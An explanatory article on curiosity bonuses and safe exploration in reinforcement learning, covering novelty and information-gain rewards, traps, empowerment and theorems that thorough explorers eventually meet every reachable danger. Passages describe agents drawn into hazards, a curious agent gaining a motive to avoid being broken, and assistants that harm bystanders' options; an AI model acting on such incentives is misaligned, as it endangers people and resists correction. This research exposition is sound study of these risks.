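# Curiosity-driven exploration and safe exploration: can a learning agent seek the unknown without causing irreversible harm?

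## What are curiosity rewards and safe exploration?

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. These methods give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations or finding out how its surroundings work. The bonus is added to the reward the designers set for the task, and sometimes replaces it. Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding unacceptable harm while the agent is still learning by trial and error. The two goals conflict because the agent cannot yet predict the dangers of the places it knows least about.

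### Why an agent has to explore

A delivery robot on its first day in an office building has no map. At each moment it is in some state, which includes its position, its battery level and which doors are open. It takes an action, such as rolling forward or pushing a door, which leads to a new state and a reward, say 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is the rule that picks an action for each state.

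Researchers model this arrangement as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a parcel delivered 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one delivered now. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

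However, the robot does not know those probabilities at first. Suppose it has found a four-minute route to the mail room along the east corridor, but a lift behind a grey door might cut the trip to one minute. If the robot always takes the best route it knows, it will never learn whether the lift exists, but if it keeps trying doors, it will deliver parcels late. This is the exploration-exploitation dilemma. Under the most basic strategy, ε-greedy, the robot takes the best action it knows most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε.

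Random action works well enough in small problems. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that it is inefficient in large ones, especially when rewards are sparse. Their standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb down a ladder, fetch a key and carry it back to a door in the first room. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from.

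### Three kinds of curiosity bonus

An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The usual recipe adds it to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

The number η sets the weight of the curiosity bonus. The learning algorithm treats both parts of the reward the same way, so the agent will plan a long route to something new just as it would plan a route to the mail room. There are many ways to compute the bonus. One of them, empowerment, rewards control over future states instead of knowledge. Three families of methods matter most here.

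The oldest idea in the theory of exploration is to count. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the bonus is

β / √N(s, a)

where β is a constant. The hundredth push on the grey door pays a tenth of what the first one paid. The square root is there for a reason: the error in an estimate from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates may still be.

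Plain counting fails for a robot with a camera because it almost never records exactly the same image twice. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) used a "pseudo-count" instead. They train a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images so far, and measure how much that probability rises after the model trains on the image once more. If the probability is ρ before and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ). For example, if an image made up 3 of the first 10, then ρ = 3/10 and, after one more sighting, ρ′ = 4/11, so the formula gives exactly 3, the true count. The formula also gives a usable number when images are only similar. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero, an agent with a bonus based on pseudo-counts learned within 50 million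 frames to navigate 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

A second family pays for surprise. The agent trains a model f to predict the next state from the present state and action, and the bonus is the size of the miss:

‖ f(s, a) − s′ ‖

where s′ is the state that actually followed. This needs no counting, and a neural network can supply the prediction.

The third family pays for information gain, meaning how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Here the agent holds a probability distribution p(θ) over the possible ways its world might behave, with θ standing for the unknown parameters. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, define the bonus for an action as the expected divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

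E[ KL( p(θ | a, s′) ‖ p(θ) ) ]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average is over the possible next states. If the robot thinks the grey door is equally likely to hide a lift or a cupboard, opening it yields one bit of information. If the robot is already 90% sure of the lift, opening the door yields about 0.47 bits on average. Opening it a second time yields nothing. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a neural network, so VIME and its successors approximate them.

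Counts and information gain are closely related. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the information gain of a density model is never larger than one over the pseudo-count, so it can shrink much faster than the square-root bonus. They combined this with a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng to conclude that an agent whose bonus is proportional to its immediate information gain explores too little for the standard guarantees of near-optimal behaviour to hold. Fast fading therefore has a drawback, although it looks like an advantage in the next problem.

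### Noise, and why some bonuses never run out

An agent can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more experience removes it. For example, a robot that does not know what is behind a door can look. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much experience the agent gains.

A prediction-error bonus rewards a robot for observing random noise as well as for finding things it can learn. Suppose a screen in the lobby shows black or white at random, with equal chances. The best possible prediction is halfway between, and it misses by the same amount every time, so the robot can collect the same bonus in front of the screen forever. An information-gain bonus instead rewards changes in the robot's beliefs. Once the robot has learned that each color appears at random half the time, seeing another one changes none of its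 beliefs, and the bonus stops.

The problem is about as old as the idea of artificial curiosity. Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for mismatches between its predictions and reality, reasoning that it would grow "bored" with each part of the world as its predictions improved. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pointed out that such an agent will fixate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, and proposed rewarding improvement in the predictor rather than its raw error. In an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly regular, the curious agent's prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

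Deep learning revived the whole programme between 2016 and 2018, and the old flaw returned. One widely used method from 2017 computed prediction error only on features of the scene that the agent could influence. This stops the agent from being drawn to a television playing in the corner, but not to one it can operate with a remote control, a weakness that *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts. The experiment behind that point comes from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), which placed a TV in a maze and let the agent's actions switch it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents came to reach the maze's reward consistently given enough time. The study also cautions that a weak model or a partly hidden state can produce the same attraction in a world with no true randomness.

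Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the information-gain bonus converges to zero as data accumulate, even in a noisy world, and that the agent's valuation of each state then converges to what the task reward alone would give. No such guarantee holds for prediction error. Their proof requires that the agent's initial beliefs not rule out the truth. The result also concerns the limit of endless data, and a robot in its first months in a building is far from that limit. Under their smoothness assumptions, convergence gets slower as the number of dimensions grows.

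Researchers often estimate information gain by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. The estimate is the entropy (the spread, in bits) of the models' averaged prediction, minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Every trained model predicts fifty-fifty for the random screen, so the two terms are equal and the bonus is zero. If half the models predict with certainty that the unopened door leads to a lift, and the other half that it leads to a cupboard, the bonus is one bit.

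Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) describe a current method of this type in *CIG*. It takes the disagreement at each step of a planned route and subtracts whatever earlier steps would already have settled, so that the agent isn't rewarded twice for one discovery. They tested it on twelve tasks, five of them with a noisy TV that responded to the agent's actions. The case for rewarding disagreement rests mostly on how well it handles noise. In the noisy grid-world mazes, the methods without an ensemble of models dropped to near-zero success, while the two that rewarded disagreement directly kept succeeding throughout training. In one of the mazes without noise, a rival method that rewards variety in the states visited had about twice as many successes as CIG.

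### Safe exploration, traps and resets

None of the three formulas contains a term for harm. An early paper on curiosity, *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006), assumes that building a model of the world is good and openly sets aside the possibility that "curiosity may kill the cat."

Ten years later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed that possibility, under the name safe exploration, as one of five practical problems about accidents in machine learning. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They assume that the designers have specified the right objective and that the damage comes from acting on too little data. The problem is then to ensure that exploratory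 actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This wording allows some harm if what the agent learns is worth it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" observes that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Some choose actions at random, and others assume that unexplored actions are good. More sophisticated strategies might do more damage than random ones, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan over many steps can get further into trouble. Yet avoiding the worst outcomes often takes little knowledge. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers could buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

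Engineers often handle unsafe exploration with hand-written rules. For example, they can program a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent running a power grid.

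An exploratory mistake is much worse than an ordinary one because the agent may be unable to undo it. A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave after entering. For the delivery robot, the bottom of a stairwell is a trap. A reset is an outside intervention that returns the agent to a starting state, such as somebody carrying the robot back up to the lobby. In a simulator, a reset takes almost no time or effort, which is one reason simulated agents can explore recklessly.

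Most theoretical work on exploration assumes that some policy leads from any state to any other, so an agent can never be trapped. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls this property ergodicity and explains it informally as meaning that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Under this assumption, an algorithm can simply favour the states it has visited least, because the worst outcome is lost time. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality when most physical systems violate it. For example, a crashed helicopter can't take off again, and a skier who descends into a valley without a lift can't get back up.

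*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) argues that nearly all of learning theory relies on some version of the assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake. One version is that the agent is periodically reset. A less obvious version grades the agent only on how well it acts from its current state, so the robot at the bottom of the stairs would get full marks because no policy could do better from there. The paper illustrates the problem with a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

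Resets matter because a small risk of being trapped adds up over many steps. If each step carries a probability ε of falling into a trap, the chance of still being free after t steps is (1 − ε)^t. With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. An agent that is reset every 100 steps has about a 10% risk of being trapped in each stretch, and then starts afresh. The calculation assumes that the risk per step never falls. An agent that learned to avoid the trap quickly enough would have a real chance of never falling into it.

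Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured the effect in simulated robots, using a setting that makes mistakes progressively harder to undo. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table, and raising the setting places the goals nearer the edge. Among agents that learned without resets, this increased the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach from 0.10 to 0.95. Among agents with resets, the share stayed at zero. The researchers then added a shelf just below the table edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but the arm could recover every one, so the losses came from irreversibility, not the difficulty of the task.

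In another task, a point-like robot has to get past a region that pulls it in and can hold it permanently. One agent, which planned with a learned model of its world, eventually learned to cross the region too fast to be caught. It was never caught when following its final policy, but larger regions caught it more often while it was still exploring.

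## How does a bonus for novelty or information lead an agent into danger?

Curiosity bonuses don't reward danger as such. They reward unfamiliar places and new knowledge, and dangerous places often score well on both counts.

### Why rare states are often dangerous

Suppose the delivery robot has crossed the lobby 10,000 times but has been near the top of the stairwell only four times, because its earlier policy kept it away from the edge. With the count bonus β/√N, another step across the lobby earns a bonus of β/100, while another step towards the stairs earns β/2, which is fifty times as much. The counts don't include the reason the robot avoided a place. The same problem arises when the robot's first data come from people. If the staff never walk under the loading crane, their data contain nothing about that spot, so the bonus is highest there.

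The more carefully an earlier policy avoided dangerous places, the larger the novelty bonus for visiting them. If the agent had wandered at random instead, the places it rarely visited would mostly be distant ones.

Danger can also keep a place unfamiliar by cutting each visit short. A robot can look around a quiet storeroom for an hour, until little there is new to it. In a simulator with resets, a robot that keeps falling down the stairs gets only a few observations each time, so the stairwell may stay nearly new for many visits.

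In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave agents playing video games a bonus for reaching unfamiliar images. They passed each game image through a neural network with fixed random weights and trained a second network to reproduce the output. The bonus was the second network's error, which is large for images unlike those the agent has seen before. In Montezuma's Revenge, once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that such states are hard to get into and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

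They also plotted the bonus over a single episode. It spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it got past an obstacle or picked up an object. The bonus is therefore high for rare events in general, including some that the designers want. Their best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, well ahead of the earlier pseudo-count agent. Removing the reward for rare events would also have kept the agent from finding those rooms.

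### What the agent learns and who gets hurt

An information-gain bonus does not depend on how the agent gets its information. Say a robot finds a cable that is equally likely to power a vending machine or a lift with people in it. The robot could find out which by pulling the plug or by reading the tag at the far end of the cable. Either action would yield one bit and earn the same bonus. If the tag is one step further away, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces its bonus to 0.9 bits, and the robot pulls the plug. Pulling the plug might even earn a larger bonus, because the robot would also learn what the alarm sounds like and how people react.

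An agent can also come to harm while learning about something harmless that is next to something deadly. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) built a small grid world with lava, which ended the episode, and ice, on which the agent slipped at random. Their agents had no task reward and ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. The agent that sought information gain explored the grid most thoroughly, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and sometimes it slipped into the lava. Learning the probabilities of slipping takes many more visits than learning an ordinary floor square, so this bonus can keep an agent on the ice for a long time. In a second set of tests, where the agent learned its own representation of the world from images, information gain also failed to distinguish randomness from the agent's ignorance, though in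 theory it should.

### Bonuses for distance

Some bonuses reward distance from familiar places. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues gave their agent a memory of what it had seen in the current episode. A neural network estimates whether the present observation is within k steps of each one in memory, and the agent gets a larger bonus if it is far from nearly all of them. This deals with the noisy TV, because a new channel is only one step away from the old one. In mazes with no task reward, the agent covered at least four times as much ground as one with a prediction-error bonus.

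In a building where the robot can undo every step, the distances out and back are about the same. At the stairwell, the robot can reach the bottom from the top in one step but can't get back up. A bonus that measured the distance back would be largest where return is impossible. Savinov and colleagues describe their check in both directions, and they train the network to judge pairs of observations by the time between them, regardless of which came first. An agent can visit both sides of a one-way step within a short time only around the moment it crosses, but it can visit two places in an ordinary corridor within a short time whenever it walks back and forth. This probably makes the far side of a one-way step look more remote, and so more rewarding, than it otherwise would.

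A later method does distinguish the two directions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, define the distance from a past state x to a new state y as

d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

where p(y | x) is the discounted share of its future that the agent will spend in y if it starts from x. The bonus is the smallest such distance from any state in the episode so far. If the agent always gets from x to y in k steps, the formula works out to k × log(1/γ). Whatever happens after the agent arrives appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. The bottom of the stairwell therefore earns the same bonus as any other place the same number of steps away, and being stuck there neither adds to the bonus nor reduces it. However, if there is plenty of new ground beyond a one-way passage, the bonus will go on paying the agent to move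 deeper into it.

Designers can also use the same sort of data to discourage actions that are hard to undo. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state where the agent took it. To estimate this, they train a network to predict which of two observations came first. If the order is almost always the same, the step between them is probably hard to undo, and the agent receives a negative reward for taking it. They note that the same function could reward such steps instead, if the task called for it.

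### A one-way door

A small example shows that an agent can choose a trap even when it understands the situation perfectly. The agent is in a safe room where it can learn 2 bits in the first step, then 1, then 0.5, halving each time. The room also has a one-way door. Going through it yields 1 bit, and the agent learns nothing after that. The discount factor is 0.9, there is no task reward, and the agent knows all these numbers.

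Taking the door now is worth 1 bit. If the agent spends one more step in the room before taking the door, it gets g + 0.9 bits, where g is the room's next gain and 0.9 is the discounted value of the door. So it waits as long as g is greater than 0.1.

| Step | Room's next gain (bits) | Wait one step, then take the door | Take the door now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
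| 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 0.9625 | 1 |

The agent goes through the door at the sixth step. Looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to leave because the room's gains only shrink, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never is again. This plan is worth about 4.16 discounted bits, compared with 3.64 for staying in the room forever and 1 for leaving at once.

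The bonus for exploring the room faded as the agent learned about it, while the bonus for going through the door never rose. This fading keeps an agent with an information-gain bonus from getting stuck at the noisy TV, but here it leaves a permanent dead end as the option with the highest bonus.

A more patient agent waits only slightly longer. The threshold is one minus the discount factor, so the agent leaves at the ninth step with a discount factor of 0.99 and at the twelfth with 0.999. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related, more general result, that sufficiently thorough explorers eventually meet every danger they can reach.

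Now add a task reward of r for every step the agent spends in the room, and give the curiosity bonus a weight of b. Taking the door is worth b, and waiting one step first is worth r + bg + 0.9b. The agent therefore waits as long as

r + bg > 0.1b

A lifetime of task reward in the room is worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r, which the agent weighs against b. Since g shrinks towards zero, the agent refuses the door forever only if r is at least 0.1b. A smaller r only delays the agent. With b = 1 and r = 0.09, it goes through the door at the ninth step.

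This condition is hardest to meet when task rewards are sparse, because r is then zero almost everywhere, and this is also when designers most need curiosity. The inequality also leaves out harm to other people. If the door crushed somebody as it closed, the agent would still leave at the same step unless the designers had known about this harm and included it in the reward.

Real agents also have to estimate what they have left to learn, and they can be wrong. For example, if an agent measures information gain by how much several models disagree, and all of them make the same mistake about the room, it will conclude too early that it has nothing left to learn there. Some bonuses don't track information properly in the first place. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a case in which several standard bonuses lead an agent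 to choose the less informative of two permanent options.

### Why a curious agent might protect itself

If the agent can instead keep learning 0.2 bits per step in the room forever, staying is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9), or 2 bits, and the agent never takes the door. A broken robot learns nothing, so a far-sighted curious agent has a reason to avoid being broken if its world has enough left to learn.

This makes the agent more cautious, but only within limits. The agent has to foresee that the door is a dead end, and it may not know that in an unfamiliar place. This caution also protects only the agent's ability to learn, and some traps offer a lot to learn. If the one-way door led to an unexplored wing worth 0.3 bits per step, going through would be worth 3 bits. The robot would leave for good, even if it could never deliver another parcel.

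Empowerment, the bonus for control over future states, rewards keeping options open more directly. It measures, in bits, how much the agent's choice of actions can influence where it ends up:

empowerment(s) = max I(actions; later state | s)

Here I is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If the robot can reliably reach any of 16 positions, its empowerment is 4 bits. At the bottom of the stairwell, where its actions make no difference, its empowerment is zero.

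Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed using empowerment as a safety signal. They argued that an agent is safe in a state where its actions can lead to many different futures, because it can then avoid bad ones. They tested the idea on a simulated ball in a box, with a thick wall between the ball and its goal. The wall had two tunnels, and the narrower one was closer to the goal. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, plus β times the empowerment of the current state. As they raised β, the ball increasingly took the wider tunnel, although it then took longer to reach the goal.

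The experiment shows that an empowerment bonus can change an agent's route, but it doesn't show that the bonus reduces accidents. Nothing in the narrow tunnel could damage the ball, which only bumped into the walls and made less progress.

Mantiuk and colleagues tested agents on a grid with lava and ice, where an agent could die. The agent that sought only empowerment never died, but it never left its starting state. Combining empowerment with information gain gave a better ratio of states discovered to deaths than either bonus alone, because the agent explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable areas once it recognized them. The benefit was smaller for the agent that learned its own representation from images. An empowerment bonus also doesn't always discourage irreversible steps. For example, it would favour going through a one-way door from a cramped room into a large hall, because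 the agent could reach more places from the hall.

The formula does not protect bystanders in the same way, because it counts only the robot's own options. The robot can injure someone without losing any reachable states, and it may even gain some if the person was blocking a corridor.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured a version of this problem. They trained an assistant to maximize one user's empowerment, rather than its own, in a 5×5 grid that also contained a bystander. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the generated layouts, depending on what it could do. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up staying on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant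 left the box there because moving it would never help the user.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned considerably less reward. The assistant must also know who the bystanders are and what actions they can take, which a robot exploring an unfamiliar building may not know.

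### Agents that avoid death because restarting is boring

Agents rewarded only for curiosity have learned to stay alive in video games, which seems to be evidence that curiosity keeps agents out of danger. The claim comes from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, which trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games.

The researchers hid the signal that a game had ended. In some games, such as Breakout, an agent can score well simply by trying to make the episode last, so the signal would have revealed part of the task. Without it, death was "just another transition", and how bad it was depended on what came next. Death returned the agent to the start of the game, which was boring because the agent had seen it many times and could predict it well, so the agent avoided dying. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated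 the longer the agent keeps the ball in play, and running out of lives brings back the same uniform wall.

This depends heavily on how people design games. The study suggests that designers arrange their games so that skilled play leads to new things. Even so, the better of the two main versions of the agent outscored random play in only 75% of the Atari games, and curious agents sometimes did worse than random play, as in Atlantis. Because a curious agent seeks novelty, it would also have a reason to die in a game where dying took it somewhere new.

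A restart also reduces the consequences of taking risks. Burda and colleagues use this to argue that an agent's expected curiosity reward should carry on past "game over". In their example, Alice is trying a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay the earlier part of the game. If her future curiosity reward dropped to zero at "game over", she might become "overly risk averse". In their experiments, agents driven only by curiosity found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when their expected curiosity reward carried on past death, and one run found 21. The difference was smaller when the agents also received the game's own reward.

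Suppose a restart returned the agent to the room after it went through the one-way door, with everything it had learned intact. The agent would lose nothing by going through, so it would take the largest gain available at each step and use the door by the third step at the latest. Without the restart, it used the door at the sixth step, so making the door permanent delayed it by only a few steps.

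A robot that can't restart should assign zero value to any learning after its destruction, but it can't discover this by being destroyed, because it won't be there to update its estimates. If it trained in a simulator that put it back at the start after every fall, it may have learned that a fall is followed by only a few dull minutes, and it will bring that estimate into the real building. *Trial without Error* (2017) observes that ordinary Atari games have no catastrophic actions, since researchers don't care if their agents die millions of times. A robot in a real stairwell needs the right estimate before its first fall, so somebody has to build it in or train the robot in a simulator where falling ends its future rewards.

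## Must an agent that explores everything end up in a trap?

Suppose the delivery robot finds two unmarked buttons, and nothing it has seen so far indicates what they do. One gives the maximum reward of 1 on every step forever, the other gives 0 forever, and after pressing one the robot can never press the other. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Intelligence doesn't help, because the robot gets evidence about the buttons only after it has chosen.

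Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same example, which goes back to work by Marcus Hutter in 2005, to show a limit on what any learning agent can guarantee. Theorists often judge an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. They call a problem learnable if some agent's average regret per step is sure to shrink to zero. Suppose a robot takes m steps in each of two worlds, one where the left button is heaven and one where the right button is. If it presses left, its regret is 0 in the first world and m in the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both. If it walks away and earns 0.5 per step elsewhere, its regret is also m/2 in both. Every strategy loses an average of at least 0.5 reward per step in one of the worlds, however many steps the robot takes.

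### Optimal from here on

Theorists therefore turned to a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proposed a strong and a weak version in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

Let h be everything the agent has done and observed before step t. Write V(h) for the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\*(h) for the most that any policy could expect after the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world of a given class,

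V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero, again in every world and with probability 1.

For example, suppose a robot has one lever that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, and it pulls the second lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These bad pulls become so rare, with only 20 in the first million steps, that the robot's average shortfall approaches zero and it passes the weak test in this world. It fails the strong test because the bad pulls never stop and, with a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.1 at each one.

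Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for all reasonable ways of discounting, no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal across all computable worlds, meaning those a computer program could simulate. A randomized agent can be strongly optimal across all of them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that an agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t will explore infinitely often, even though the probability goes to zero.

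Neither version penalizes an agent for falling into a trap. V and V\* start from the same history, so once the robot has pressed the wrong button, both are zero and so is the shortfall. Aslanides (2017) notes in *AIXIjs* that every policy is asymptotically optimal after falling into such a trap. Leike adds that an agent must explore traps to meet the standard, because they might contain hidden treasure. He concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, and credits the wording to Toby Ord.

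### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this remark into two theorems in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider all worlds with computable probabilities. These worlds can change their rules over time, never return to the same state and never reset the agent. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward only when it correctly says whether the current step number is prime or composite.

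The theorems depend on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the robot passes a red button every day and has pressed it twice without effect. An asymptotically optimal robot must still press it a third time.

Let W be the real world, and let W₃ be a world that behaves exactly like W until the third press and then gives the maximum reward forever. If a program can simulate W, a slightly longer program with a counter can simulate W₃. So W₃ belongs to the class, and the robot must be asymptotically optimal in W₃ too.

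If the robot never presses the button again, it has the same experiences in W₃ as in W, so it behaves the same way in both. But in W₃ pressing the button is worth 1, the highest possible value. If the robot's value in W stays below 1 by some fixed margin, then in W₃ it falls short of the optimal value by at least that margin every time it passes the button. This contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in W₃, so it must press a third time. The same argument applies to a world W₄, where the fourth press leads to heaven, and to every later press, so the robot presses the button infinitely often.

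The lemma extends from single actions to plans of any length. Suppose the robot carries out the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often. Each time, it is one step away from completing the plan, and completing it once more might lead to heaven. So the robot must also take the fifth step infinitely often. This holds for every plan that a program can specify, starting from any recognizable situation that keeps coming up.

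The argument holds even if the robot gives W₃ a probability of one in a trillion. Asymptotic optimality is a guarantee about every world in the class, so failing in a single far-fetched world is enough to break it.

The proviso about a fixed margin is the "No Heaven" assumption, which says that no sequence of actions in the real world has a value that approaches 1. The assumption still allows frequent high rewards. A robot that receives the maximum reward on every second step satisfies it, because with a discount factor of 0.9 its value never rises above 0.53. Without the assumption, a robot that already received nearly maximal rewards forever could ignore the button, because it could gain almost nothing more in W₃. Designers could in principle arrange such rewards, but the researchers observe that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy.

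### Killed or incapacitated

Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed each time it drives past the stairwell at full speed. The robot keeps passing the stairwell, so by the lemma it will do so at full speed infinitely often. Because the risk per attempt never falls, the robot's chance of surviving goes to zero.

The first theorem generalizes this by stating that, with probability 1, every event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The second theorem applies to weakly optimal agents, but covers only situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. A weakly optimal robot that passed the stairwell only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on might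 never try it.

It may seem that an agent could escape by exploring less and less. Shaik and Venkataraman write the chance that an agent is still free as a product:

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₜ)

where εₖ is the risk of falling into a trap at step k. Say every exploratory step is fatal, and from step 2 onwards the agent explores at step k with probability 1/k. The product is then exactly 1/t, which goes to zero. If the agent explores with probability 1/k² instead, the product never falls below one half, so the agent has an even chance of staying free forever. But it then explores only a finite number of times, which is too few for asymptotic optimality.

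The researchers call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it. A chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot that loses every means of self-destruction usually loses many other abilities too. Their example is mental hospitals that keep pens away from patients. A robot locked in an empty padded room with permanent power would be incapacitated in this sense, as would a robot whose chance of destroying itself, whatever it tried, kept shrinking towards zero. The theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated, but in a building with stairs, lifts and electrical sockets, destruction seems likelier.

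The researchers deliberately don't define destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, and the theorem holds either way. It also holds for welcome events, such as finding the lift, and for injuries to bystanders, provided the agent's observations would reveal them.

### Explorers driven by information, and one that isn't

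The lemma shows that a thorough agent must press the button, but not what would make it press. Three designs illustrate what could. The robot's experience fits W and W₃ equally well, so waiting can't change their relative probabilities. Suppose the robot considers only these two worlds, gives W₃ a probability of 1%, and would learn which world it is in from a third press. That press would yield about 0.08 bits of information on average, and this amount stays the same until the robot presses.

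Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp alternates between gathering information and pursuing reward. It calculates how much information it could gain within its planning horizon. If that amount exceeds a threshold, it spends the whole horizon exploring. Otherwise it takes one step towards the highest expected reward and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so it will eventually drop below 0.08 bits and the robot will press the button.

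Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the strongly optimal agent that Cohen and colleagues built in 2019. It considers "expeditions" of every length and follows each with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)) for an expedition of m steps. The cap is 1/2 for one step and 1/12 for two. Inq decides again at every step, so it finishes a long expedition only if it happens to continue many times in a row. As long as it expects to gain 0.08 bits from pressing the button, the chance that it does so stays above a fixed positive level, so it is bound to press eventually. The proof that Inq becomes optimal requires that it not grow ever more farsighted, which a constant discount factor ensures.

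Both agents explore less over time because their initial beliefs leave only a finite amount of information to gain. The same decline lets a curious agent stop watching the noisy TV. Both agents therefore try dangerous things less often, but they never stop entirely.

Thompson sampling has no bonus for information. The agent picks a world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, then picks again. If W₃ has a probability of 1%, the agent has about a 63% chance of picking it at least once in 100 picks, and when it does, the robot heads for the button. Leike proved that this agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, but left open whether the agent is weakly optimal. The later paper counts it as weakly optimal. Whether it qualifies matters little here, because Cohen, Catt and Hutter report that all three agents try everything, even in worlds where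 the No Heaven assumption fails.

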